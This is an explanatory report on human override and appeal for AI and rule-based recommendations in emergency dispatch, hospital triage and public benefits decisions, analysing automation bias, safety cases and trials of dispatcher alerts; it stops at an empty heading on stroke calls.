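# Human override and appeal in AI-assisted triage, emergency dispatch and public benefits decisions

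## What the systems recommend and where people can intervene

In emergency dispatch, hospital triage and public benefits, staff decide who gets help, how quickly and how much. Some now use software that produces recommendations. A recommendation is any score, category, alert or proposed decision that the system shows to a person or passes to the next step. Two safeguards can limit the harm from a wrong recommendation. A worker can overrule it before it takes effect. If no one does, the person affected can appeal and have someone review the case.

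It is unclear how much these safeguards achieve. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warned in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person to the process does not by itself improve outcomes, and should not be used to deflect blame for what the system did. People also accept bad recommendations and ignore good ones, and correcting one habit can make the other worse.

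### A collapse, a chest pain, a claim

A woman calls the emergency number because her father has collapsed and she can't tell whether he is breathing. In *Governing AI in emergency communications*, police chief Christopher Ramos describes a sequence that has barely changed since the 1980s, in which a person answers, enters information into a system, sets a priority and dispatches an officer. For a collapse, the dispatcher would send an ambulance. While the caller is still talking, software can use the sound of the call, the caller's location and whatever the dispatcher types to produce a priority code, a question to ask next, or an alert that the patient could be in cardiac arrest. Researchers tried this kind of alert on live calls in Copenhagen. The dispatcher has seconds to act, usually by sending an ambulance and talking the caller through chest compressions.

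KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls* describes two tools in use in the Washington State county. Ava, a virtual assistant, answers the non-emergency line, where people complain about noise and fireworks. It transfers the call to a human dispatcher if it turns out to be an emergency, and callers can also ask for a person. Cora, which the county is piloting on real 911 calls, logs notes and addresses and shows dispatchers reference points and questions that fit the emergency, without dictating what they say.

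A dispatcher can ignore a prompt from Cora that they find unhelpful. But if Ava misclassifies an emergency as routine, no dispatcher sees a decision to overrule, so the caller has to notice the problem and ask for a human.

When a 60-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with tightness in his chest, a triage nurse asks what brought him in, measures his pulse, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen level, and gives him an urgency rank, commonly one of five. A triage system can use the same measurements, his age, the nurse's notes and perhaps his earlier records to suggest a rank or estimate his risk of needing intensive care. The nurse acts on the suggestion or estimate within minutes. If she underestimates his urgency (under-triage), he may get worse in the waiting room. If she overestimates it (over-triage), someone sicker may wait behind him.

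Some triage tools operate without a nurse. EDPS describes the symptom checker that Babylon Health ran within an NHS general-practice service, which gave patients assessments and advice around the clock. In 2018 the healthcare regulator reported that the checker had sometimes failed to detect serious conditions, including heart attacks. Because the advice went directly to patients, they were the first people who could question it.

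The benefits case moves more slowly. A woman whose employer has cut her hours applies for food assistance. She states her income, rent and household size, and uploads her pay slips. The agency's system checks her statements against wage or tax records, applies the eligibility rules and recommends approving the claim, refusing it, paying a certain amount or holding it for a fraud check. A caseworker may confirm the recommendation, or the system may send it straight to payment. The claimant may hear nothing until a letter arrives days or weeks later.

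EDPS uses a similar example to describe good design. If the records conflict with the income the claimant declared, or if her hardship is undocumented, the system should alert a caseworker and, where necessary, hand over control. But EDPS points out that a system can register high uncertainty and still continue if it has no mechanism for stopping and passing the case to a person.

### Rules, predictions and generated text

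Some of these systems use only fixed rules, which most engineers would not call AI. A fixed rule is a written condition, such as refusing benefits if monthly income exceeds the limit. The same facts always give the same answer, and anyone with access to the rule can read it.

Engineers build a prediction model by fitting a statistical pattern to thousands of past calls or hospital visits with known outcomes. The model then estimates a probability for each new case, such as a 30% chance that the patient will need admission. Someone has to choose the probability at which an alert appears. A lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms, so the recommendation already includes a human judgement about which error is worse.

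A language model generates text based on patterns in a very large amount of existing text. It can summarise a call, draft a refusal letter or converse with a caller.

The reviewer's job differs for each type of output. A wrong rule gives the same wrong answer in every matching case, so a caseworker who corrects one claim leaves the others wrong. A prediction model with a good overall record will still be wrong about some individuals, and a probability alone gives the nurse little indication of which ones. A language model may write a fluent summary that omits the crucial detail, and the dispatcher can catch this only by going back to the recording or remembering the call.

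Fixed rules belong in this discussion alongside newer software. The EDPS counts them as automated decision-making even when no AI is involved. Simple rules can produce thousands of wrong decisions, and they were involved in several of the best-documented failures in benefits systems. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, calculated debts by spreading a year's income evenly across fortnights. Whether a system uses fixed rules or AI, a human check works only if the reviewer has the time, information and authority to notice an error and act on it.

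### Where a person can step in

People can first intervene while they are making the decision and can see the system's recommendation, as when a dispatcher sees an alert or a triage nurse sees a suggested rank for a patient. The dispatcher or nurse makes the decision, and the recommendation is one of several inputs.

Elsewhere the system drafts the whole decision and a person approves it before it takes effect, as when a caseworker opens a proposed refusal. The refusal may wait until the caseworker signs it, or it may go out overnight unless she stops it. Both arrangements involve a human, but in a busy office the choice of default could produce very different results.

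After the decision takes effect, the remaining way to intervene is an appeal. A reviewer reopens the case, often with facts from the claimant that the system did not have.

An override is a person's choice to depart from the recommendation before it takes effect, either while making the decision or while approving it. An appeal is a request by the affected person, or someone acting for them, that a reviewer look at the decision and change it. EDPS concentrates on the period before the output takes effect, which it regards as potentially the most consequential because a person can still prevent the harm. It calls oversight "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the decisions and is more than a formality, and "effective" when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes. An arrangement can include a human and meet neither standard. EDPS argues that if the operator accepts an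 output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, which Ben Wagner named "quasi-automation" in 2019.

That habit of acceptance is close to what researchers call automation bias, which means following a system's output, or missing what it missed, despite available evidence that it is wrong. A dispatcher shows automation bias if a caller describes her father gasping and the dispatcher treats the call as routine because no alert appeared. The term does not apply to a caseworker who relies on a false wage record she had no means of questioning, although the claimant still goes without money. EDPS uses the term more loosely, to cover the way outputs frame the available choices and nudge people toward a conclusion.

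Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, means disregarding the system's output when it is right. Distinguishing either failure from sound judgement requires knowing the truth about the case, which staff may learn late or never. So a hospital that only counts overrides can't tell whether its nurses are correcting errors or introducing them.

The deployer (the hospital, dispatch centre or agency that uses the system, not the vendor that supplies it) may write a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system and the people who work with it are acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For example, a safety case for a cardiac-arrest alert might claim that dispatchers will notice the arrests the alert misses. Accuracy figures for the software cannot support that claim, because it is about dispatchers. The evidence has to come from dispatchers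 using the alert on the kinds of calls the centre receives.

### Time and reversibility

An appeal takes too long to help someone in cardiac arrest. HealthDay's *When Every Minute Counts, More 911 Callers Are Waiting For Help* (2026) reported a Washington Post analysis of 173 million US emergency calls from 2018 through 2025. In 2025, roughly 14% of patients with suspected cardiac arrest died at the scene when a crew arrived in five minutes or less, compared with 52% when help took up to ten minutes and nearly 67% when it took up to twenty.

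The Post did not link any single death to a slow ambulance, and the comparison is rough because places with slow ambulances differ from places with fast ones in other ways. A patient who collapsed long before anyone called also has poor odds however fast the crew drives. But the figures give a sense of the time scale on which dispatch errors matter. A dispatcher who loses two or three minutes to a wrong recommendation may have lost the patient's best chance of survival, which a later review cannot restore.

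Sending ambulances as a precaution can also delay help for others, because ambulances are scarce and a crew at a false alarm can't take the next call. About 1 in 39 of the most urgent calls in 2025 involved a wait of at least half an hour, up from about 1 in 57 in 2018. In rural areas, it was about 1 in 10. Dispatch therefore has to rely mainly on overrides to protect against both missed emergencies and false alarms. A review afterwards can improve the software or training for later callers.

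A wrongful refusal of benefits can last for months, harming the household each time a payment fails to arrive, but this also leaves time to correct it. The agency can restore the benefit and pay the arrears, provided the claimant learns of the decision, the reasons for it and how to contest it. Notice and appeal therefore matter more here than in dispatch. They can't fully replace a check before the decision, because arrears come too late to buy food the household needed months earlier. However, an appeal can catch errors a caseworker might miss, since the caseworker often sees only the file, while the claimant knows which entry in it is wrong.

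Triage falls somewhere between emergency dispatch and benefits decisions. The nurse can reassess the man with chest pain while he waits, and he or his wife can make a quick, informal appeal by telling the desk that he feels worse. But for a stroke or a severe infection, an hour in the wrong queue can do lasting harm, and a patient who is confused or alone may not protest.

### How widely 911 centres use AI

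Staff shortages are one reason for the interest in AI. In a survey of 1,379 emergency centre staff, cited in Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*, 74% reported open positions. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, in *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), described a gradual introduction of AI as decision support. NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency, also uses that term in a fact sheet, but the fact sheet includes "automating initial detection and triage", which seems to go beyond support. Ramos describes the pilots that take non-emergency calls, assess urgency and route them as still limited in scope. Ava alone, however, has handled more than 220,000 calls in Snohomish County since 2024, and the chief executive of Aurelian, the company that makes it, says that about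 40% of departments in Washington State use it. Seattle's fire department analysed medical 911 calls with AI for more than two years without public disclosure, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). The broadest recent figure is from December 2026, when Carey (2026) reported in *Survey* that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. The survey drew on 740 emergency communications professionals, who wanted AI to start with routine tasks such as transcription, non-emergency calls and translation.

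The survey appears to be the work of APCO International, an association of emergency communications professionals, and RapidSOS, a company that sells technology to 911 centres. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026), published the same week, names both organisations and lists the same three priority uses, but gives a figure of two-thirds rather than 42%. The gap probably reflects different definitions of "exploring", which is a reason to treat both figures with caution. Even the lower figure groups centres that run AI on every call with centres that are still comparing products. The respondents are individuals, several of whom may work at the same centre, and people interested in AI may be more likely to reply. Both organisations also have a stake in the subject. APCO International's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications*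 records that APCO announced a partnership in 2026 to put its call protocols into a commercial assistance tool. Even an accurate adoption figure does not show how often dispatchers override a recommendation or whether they are right when they do.

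## When a human check reduces harm

The safety case for a cardiac-arrest alert starts with a claim about the dispatchers who use it. The claim might be that fewer people die when dispatchers can ignore the alert, or act without one, than would die if dispatchers always followed the software's recommendations.

Comparing dispatchers who have the alert with the alert alone tests the human check, while comparing them with dispatchers who have no alert tests the software. A centre can easily pick the wrong comparison, and a good result on one may reveal little about the other.

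Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat human oversight as one layer of safety within a larger risk management system. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. So for each way the AI system could hurt someone, the deployer has to explain what a person would do about it and give some reason to believe the person would do it.

### What can go wrong, and what a person could do

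Suppose the triage tool gives a man with chest pain a low urgency rank. Gaube and colleagues divide catching such an error into steps. The relevant information has to be available, and the nurse has to notice it and interpret it correctly. She then needs the authority, the skill and a workable way to change the rank. Some errors are missed at each step. As an invented example, if the relevant information is available in 80% of wrong rankings, the nurse notices and interprets it correctly in 70% of those, and she acts in 70% of those, she corrects about 39% of the errors. A competent nurse can therefore leave most of the tool's errors uncorrected. The hospital needs evidence from nurses using the tool on cases whose correct rank has been independently established, including cases the tool gets wrong. A survey asking nurses whether they feel free to override the tool covers only part of the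 last step.

A recommendation can also fit the data and still be wrong about the person. If wage records lag by a month, a claimant whose employer has just cut her hours still looks like a full-time worker. A caseworker can learn about the cut by talking to her, but not by reading the same records as the system. The agency therefore has to show that its reviewers have information the system lacks and that they weigh it sensibly.

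Staff also have to take over when the system goes down. To show that they can, the centre needs to run timed drills with the software switched off and a realistic number of staff on shift. It should repeat these drills because dispatchers who have worked with prompts for years may lose practice at working without them. A county that has handed its non-emergency line to a virtual assistant may also no longer have enough people to answer the phone during an outage.

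The hardest hazard for front-line staff to catch is a change in the people the system serves. A triage model fitted to a hospital's past patients may do worse when a new virus changes what a fever indicates. EDPS considers it a mistake to assume that systems will stay within the conditions their designers planned for, and cites a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. A driver watching the road might have seen the truck, but a single nurse is unlikely to see enough serious cases to notice that a triage tool has gone from missing 5 in 100 of them to missing 10.

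Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, where someone reviews pooled results over days or weeks and can have the tool retrained or redesigned. Slow drift in the tool's performance requires systemic oversight. Evidence of this oversight would be outcome data by month and patient group, plus a named person with the power to suspend the tool.

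*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several kinds of evidence that a safety case can use, including user studies, comparisons with a human or system baseline, structured expert judgement, and field data such as logs and drift reports. A new tool will probably have many test results for the software but little evidence about the staff beyond expert judgement. That may be enough to justify a supervised pilot, but it is weak evidence that the human check prevents deaths.

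### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

A woman who has lost her food assistance may want a person to consider her circumstances, even if that person would also refuse her. Some philosophers and lawyers think she is owed this. Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, draws on work arguing that justice for individuals requires human judgement wherever a decision involves ethics and context. He also cites studies in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. A separate reason for human review is accountability, because someone should be able to explain the refusal and answer for it.

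These reasons can hold even when the reviewer corrects no errors, but they aren't evidence of safety, and an agency that relies on them should say so. If its reviewers introduce more errors than they remove, some claimants will get wrong decisions because the agency kept human review on principle. That might be acceptable for a judgement about undocumented hardship. It is much harder to defend in dispatch, where callers mostly want an ambulance. Review also does little for people's dignity when a caseworker approves refusals without reading them.

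### Counting corrections and new errors

On safety alone, adding a review to a system's recommendations reduces expected harm when

p·h·Lw > (1 − p)·f·Lf + c

Here p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, h is the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer makes wrong. Lw is the loss from leaving a wrong recommendation in place, Lf is the loss from making a right one wrong, and c is the harm from delay per case. The left side is the average harm per case that review prevents, and the right side is the average harm it adds.

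In 1,000 cases with p = 5%, h = 40% and f = 2%, the system gets 50 wrong, and the reviewer corrects 20 of them. The system gets the other 950 right, but the reviewer changes 19 of those to wrong decisions. The review therefore adds only one correct decision overall, even though the reviewer leaves 98% of correct recommendations alone. The table repeats the calculation with a more accurate system and with unequal losses. All the numbers are illustrative, and the last column counts the smaller of the two losses as 1.

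| Assumptions (h = 40%, f = 2%) | Errors corrected per 1,000 | Errors introduced per 1,000 | Net gain before delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 5%, equal losses | 20 | 19 | +1 |
| p = 1%, equal losses | 4 | 19.8 | −15.8 |
| p = 1%, Lw ten times Lf | 4 | 19.8 | +20.2 |
| p = 5%, Lf three times Lw | 20 | 19 | −37 |

The gain in the first row is so small that delay cancels it if c exceeds a thousandth of the loss from one error. In the second row, the tool has improved and the reviewer hasn't changed, but the review now does harm because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to overturn by mistake. With equal losses and no delay, this reviewer's benefit and harm balance when the tool is wrong about 4.8% of the time.

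The result can reverse when the two kinds of mistake do unequal harm. At p = 1%, review reduces harm, before counting delay, if leaving an error uncorrected does more than about five times as much harm as overturning a correct recommendation. That could describe a dispatcher who sometimes sends an ambulance the software considered unnecessary and occasionally saves someone it missed. The last row is closer to a dispatcher who dismisses correct cardiac arrest alerts, where a wrong override may lead to a death. A centre should therefore measure upgrades and downgrades separately, because an average could hide a dangerous habit.

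Reviewing fewer cases can also help. Suppose the 1% tool flags 100 of its 1,000 cases as uncertain, and those 100 contain 8 of its 10 errors. The same reviewer, looking only at the flagged cases, corrects about 3 errors and introduces about 2. The other 900 cases avoid the delay, but the 2 errors among them go uncorrected. This approach works only if the tool tends to be uncertain where it is wrong. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar rule for sending uncertain cases to a person. That paper is purely theoretical and concerns invoices and bank statements, so it supports the logic of the formula but is not evidence of how nurses or dispatchers behave.

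The formula assumes h and f are fixed, but they almost certainly aren't. Gaube and colleagues note that people are bad at monitoring passively for long periods, so h could fall as the tool improves and errors become rare. The formula also assumes someone can tell which recommendations were wrong, which is reasonable for a cardiac arrest but much less so for a judgement about hardship. Finally, it adds up losses regardless of who bears them, so a review that helps on average could still make things worse for one group.

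### Green's objection

Green's argument amounts to saying that governments have assumed a high h and a low f without checking. He surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Policies of the first kind, he argues, can be satisfied by a token human. The rest ask people to do something that, on his reading of the evidence, they mostly can't: tell good recommendations from bad ones and override only the bad. (The experiments behind that reading come up later, under automation bias.)

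Checking an algorithm's predictions is difficult partly because agencies usually adopt the algorithm for predicting better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to check it. Green follows the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described this in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one.

He also finds a contradiction in what policymakers want from the human check. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing. It upheld the sentence in that case on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

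Green also concludes from this that oversight policies themselves cause harm. A promise of human review reassures the public about tools that agencies should have fixed or rejected. Austria's employment service, for instance, praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but when people objected, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" for staff to review. The promise also shifts blame from the leaders who bought the system to the workers who operate it.

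Under Green's alternative, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in a decision before adopting one. Some uses would be off limits. For the rest, the human role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous testing, the algorithm can handle most of the decision-making, and too much human involvement may make the results worse. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, with the algorithm added only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

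The agency would then test people and the algorithm together, first with laypeople in a lab, then with the staff who would use it. It would publish the results and could go ahead only if the public or an elected body approved. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

### Replies from the field

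Two studies of child-protection hotlines give the best evidence against Green's pessimism. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault fed wrong inputs into the model, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with around 30% of the others, so they were evidently relying on more than the displayed score.

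The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The tool marked some cases for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline one. Workers declined 34% of these cases overall and 43% of those marked by mistake because of the fault. The difference is in the right direction but isn't large. These figures can't be used as h and f in the formula, because a worker can have good reasons not to investigate a family with a correctly calculated high score. Green contrasted this study with other evidence that algorithmic errors worsen experts' judgement.

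*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a randomised trial in another US county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random set of families, they could also consult an algorithm's score, which they were free to disregard. Injury-related hospital admissions fell by 21% among children in the group with the score, although the overall rate of investigations didn't change and the teams did not simply investigate more high-scoring children. The score used past child welfare records, while the workers also had the current allegation. The gains were concentrated in the more complex cases.

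Because the trial randomised access to the tool, this impressive result shows directly that giving people the tool helped. The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, which was legally and practically infeasible, so Grimon and Mills estimated how such a group would have fared. They concluded that workers with the tool would probably have done better than the tool alone. That estimate is plausible but much less certain than the 21% figure.

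Green could accept both studies without changing his position much, since they are the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce. But they do undermine any blanket claim that people can't oversee algorithms. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research as mixed and sets out to derive the conditions under which oversight is effective, which seems a better use of the evidence than a verdict for or against oversight. Part of the disagreement is also about what counts as oversight. Green means human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output, whereas Gaube and colleagues include the people who watch for drift and retrain or withdraw a tool, and his critique has much less force against that work.

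Green's own remedy also has a weakness. An agency that wants a tool has a strong incentive to write a flattering justification for it, and a city council may struggle to judge a study of nurses' override behaviour. Green concedes that involving the public properly remains an open challenge.

Supporters of human oversight can also be careless with evidence. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on public benefits, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) state that human oversight improves outcomes and reduces the likelihood of harm, though it is no panacea. Their footnote cites Green's article, in which he argues nearly the opposite. Their main advice, which is closer to his, is to consider first whether an algorithm is appropriate for the situation and not to use it if it isn't.

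### Why review cannot rescue an unfit tool

The formula makes review look most valuable when the tool is very inaccurate. If the same reviewer checks 1,000 cases from a tool that is wrong in 40% of them, she corrects 160 errors and introduces 12, a net gain of 148. But 252 people still get the wrong decision. With the tool that was wrong in 5% of cases, her review had a net gain of only one case, and 49 people got the wrong decision. A large number of successful overrides can therefore be a sign that the agency should never have bought the system. The formula can show that review improves on the tool, but not that the result is good enough to use.

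More diligent review won't always prevent harm. If the rule itself is wrong, as with Robodebt's averaging of annual income, a caseworker who confirms that the system applied it correctly will still approve the wrong result. If the tool leaves out something the decision depends on, the caseworker has to account for it in every case while being influenced by a score calculated without it. Green argues that the agency should fix the algorithm or, if it can't, stop using it. He adds that some tools would be unjust even with perfect review because their purpose is objectionable.

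### Why each setting needs its own test

A result from one workplace may not carry over to another, because h and f depend on the people and their working conditions as much as on the software. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) cites psychological research finding that over-reliance depends partly on organisational and contextual factors that the deployer controls. The Allegheny workers could look up a family's records and had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later would do as well. The teams in Grimon and Mills's trial discussed each family together, which a dispatcher with a caller on the line can't do. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say that existing research gives no concrete answers about which oversight techniques apply to public benefits.

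A deployer therefore has to measure how often its own staff correct the tool's errors, which can take thousands of cases. Lonkar suggests recording whether the reviewer corrected an error, accepted an error, changed a correct output or passed on an ambiguous case. The same log would suit a hospital or dispatch centre, provided someone later determines the right answer for a sample of cases, including some where nobody overrode the recommendation. If the tool is wrong 1% of the time, 1,000 cases contain only about 10 errors. If a team corrected 4 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true correction rate would run from about 12% to 74%. Estimating the rate to within 10 percentage points either way would take roughly 9,000 cases.

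Planting known errors in simulated cases is much quicker and fits the lab tests that Green proposes, but staff may not behave in a simulation as they do at work. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that call workers may respond differently to a hypothetical call than to a real allegation of child abuse.

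## Emergency calls: how dispatchers respond to AI alerts

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in Copenhagen of whether dispatchers would recognise more cardiac arrests with an AI alert than without it. The calls date from 2018 and 2019, and speech recognition has improved a lot since. But the trial is mainly about what people did with the alert, and nobody seems to have repeated it.

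### From a caller's voice to an alert

In Copenhagen, the police answer emergency calls first and bring in a medical dispatcher, who is a nurse or paramedic. While the caller talks, one model turns the audio into text, and another estimates the probability of a cardiac arrest every second from all the text so far. If the probability passes a threshold the researchers chose in advance, a conspicuous alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen.

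The dispatcher can ignore the alert. If she heeds it, her instructions are to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* uses the system as an example of a tool that doesn't explain its predictions. She therefore can't tell whether the software detected a description of gasping that she missed or only reacted to the word "unconscious".

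### What the trial found

The service received 226,130 calls during the trial, but the software processed only 169,049 of them because the servers were too small. It flagged 5,847 calls as possible cardiac arrests, of which 5,242 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned each eligible call to a group in which dispatchers saw the alert or a group in which the software only recorded it. They then excluded calls that Denmark's cardiac arrest registry did not confirm as arrests, along with some others, such as repeat calls about the same patient. That left 654 confirmed arrests.

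Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = .15). One table in the paper gives 93.7% instead of 93.1%, possibly because two calls were left out of the denominator (296 of 316). The discrepancy is not explained in the paper, but the conclusion is the same with either figure.

The alert didn't help dispatchers recognise an arrest faster either. Both groups took about 1.7 minutes. The software usually detected the arrest first, and dispatchers who saw the alert took another 20 seconds on average, compared with 22 seconds for those who didn't see it. Dispatchers gave instructions for chest compressions in 64.8% of calls with the alert and 61.9% without, again not a significant difference.

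A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in recognition runs from 2 percentage points worse to 7 points better with the alert, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a small one. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 points, but a gain that large turned out to be impossible because dispatchers without the alert missed only 9.5% of these arrests.

The trial also included only arrests that the software had caught. It therefore can't show whether dispatchers who get used to the alert become less watchful when none appears, and a safety case would need evidence on that.

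### Why most alerts were false

Across all the processed calls, the software identified 85.0% of arrests (its sensitivity), compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. It correctly left alone 97.4% of the other calls (its specificity), compared with 99.6% for dispatchers. Because only about 1 call in 150 concerned an arrest, this small difference in specificity produces many more false alarms. The table applies these rates to 10,000 calls, about 66 of them arrests.

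| Per 10,000 calls | Dispatchers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests identified | 51 | 56 |
| Arrests missed | 15 | 10 |
| False alarms | 40 | 258 |

The software found five more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but it also raised over 200 more false alarms. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were true cases, was 17.8%, compared with 55.8% for the dispatchers.

These figures depend on the threshold. The paper reports results at only one threshold, so it doesn't show that the software distinguishes cardiac arrests from other calls better than dispatchers do. Dispatchers would presumably also find more arrests if their centre told them to act on the slightest suspicion.

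Blomberg and colleagues estimate that heeding every alert would have found 54 more arrests. The paper doesn't explain this figure, but it equals the 32 arrests that dispatchers missed without the alert plus the 22 they missed with it, so it appears to cover only the 654 arrests in the trial analysis. Across all 1,110 arrests in the processed calls, the 7.5-percentage-point gap in sensitivity suggests a larger number, about 83. That is a net figure, because it subtracts arrests that dispatchers recognised and the software missed.

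If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would also have sent more vehicles. Of the 4,283 false alerts among the randomised calls, nearly two thirds involved patients who got a full cardiac-arrest response anyway, which left 1,519 that would have needed an upgrade. Those upgrades would have meant about 28 extra full responses for each additional arrest found, and 2.7% more ambulances sent with lights and sirens, or about three more a day. Not every patient whose arrest is found survives, so the number of extra responses per life saved would be higher, but the trial did not estimate it.

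### Were dispatchers wrong to ignore it?

Blomberg and colleagues attribute the disappointing result to dispatchers not complying with the alerts, and say that in hindsight they should have trained the dispatchers more. The 22 cardiac arrests that dispatchers missed despite an alert count as under-reliance.

An alert matters to a dispatcher only when she disagrees with it, because it adds nothing if she already suspects a cardiac arrest. The software was right in about 3% of disagreements, based on 54 missed arrests and 1,519 false alerts that had not led to a full response. This estimate is rough because the first figure is based on what dispatchers recognised and the second on what they sent. After a few months of this, a sensible dispatcher would probably pay less attention to the alerts.

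Even so, 3% may be enough to justify sending the ambulance. On those figures, heeding the alert reduces harm if missing an arrest is more than about 28 times as bad as sending an unnecessary full response. That condition seems easy to meet when crews are free, but it is much harder to meet when only one ambulance is available and someone else may need it. A dispatcher can't work this out during a call, so the centre should decide in advance how many false alarms it will accept and set the threshold to match.

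The centre could also give dispatchers an option between ignoring the alert and sending a full response. They could ask again whether the patient is breathing normally, which takes a few seconds. The trial didn't test this, and later work on the software's mistakes suggests it wouldn't always help.

In *When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023), trained auditors reviewed calls that the Copenhagen software had got wrong. Of the cardiac arrests it missed, 28% involved a patient who was reportedly breathing normally, 31% involved a caller who described a completely different condition, and 23% involved a language barrier. A dispatcher hearing the same words could easily make the same mistake, but can ask more questions.

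In 28% of the false alarms, the alert was still reasonable because the caller said the patient was unconscious, which is an emergency whether or not the heart has stopped. Another 13% concerned people with irreversible signs of death, and a dispatcher who ignored those alerts was almost certainly right.

### A Swedish trial in which dispatchers followed the advice

Few researchers have tested dispatch software on live calls since the Copenhagen trial. For *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) searched six databases for studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only two of the 18 they found were randomised trials, including the Copenhagen trial. They left out preprints and conference papers, so they may have missed some studies.

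The other trial, conducted in Sweden, concerned a different decision. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied how dispatchers choose between several waiting low-priority patients when one ambulance becomes free. The dispatcher selected the waiting patients on screen. In a random half of cases, the software then marked the patient it rated at highest risk and showed a confidence level for that assessment. The dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls, and could send the ambulance to a different patient.

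Here the advice clearly changed dispatchers' choices. They gave the ambulance to the software's top-ranked patient in 80.9% of cases when they could see the ranking and 54.0% when they couldn't. Their choices also seem to have improved. A choice counted as correct if the chosen patient turned out to have the worst vital signs, or tied for the worst, on a standard score. Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of cases with the advice and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have been correct in 55.7% of cases.

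The improvement is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00 to 1.63, barely excluding no effect. The researchers stopped at 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500 because one of them needed the study for a doctoral thesis. They acknowledge that changing the random seed used to fill in missing vital signs can determine whether the result is significant. Some dispatchers may also have repeated the comparison when it assigned them to the group without advice. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial as raising some concerns.

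Dispatchers' overrides seem to have made choices worse on balance. Spangler and colleagues estimate that always following the software would have raised the share of correct choices from 68.3% to 72.2%. Since dispatchers overrode it in only about a fifth of cases, it must have been right roughly 20 percentage points more often than they were in those cases. This is the pattern Green would expect, although the researchers added the analysis afterwards, and vital signs don't capture everything a nurse might reasonably consider.

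The confidence indicator made almost no difference to whether dispatchers followed the advice. They accepted 81.7% of high-confidence recommendations and 80.3% of low-confidence ones, although the software was correct in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and only 67.4% of low-confidence cases. If the software had decided the high-confidence cases and dispatchers the rest, an estimated 71.8% of choices would have been correct, which is no better than following the software every time.

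Neither trial tested why the Swedish dispatchers followed the advice when the Danish ones largely didn't, but the tasks were very different. In Sweden, the dispatcher asked for the recommendation, had a minute or two to discuss it, and was going to send exactly one ambulance whatever she decided. In Copenhagen, the alert interrupted a call, was usually wrong, and required the dispatcher to send more vehicles. Sweden's dispatchers were also choosing among patients whom a nurse had already judged low priority, so their willingness to follow advice is weak evidence of how they would treat a cardiac-arrest alert.

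### Stroke calls

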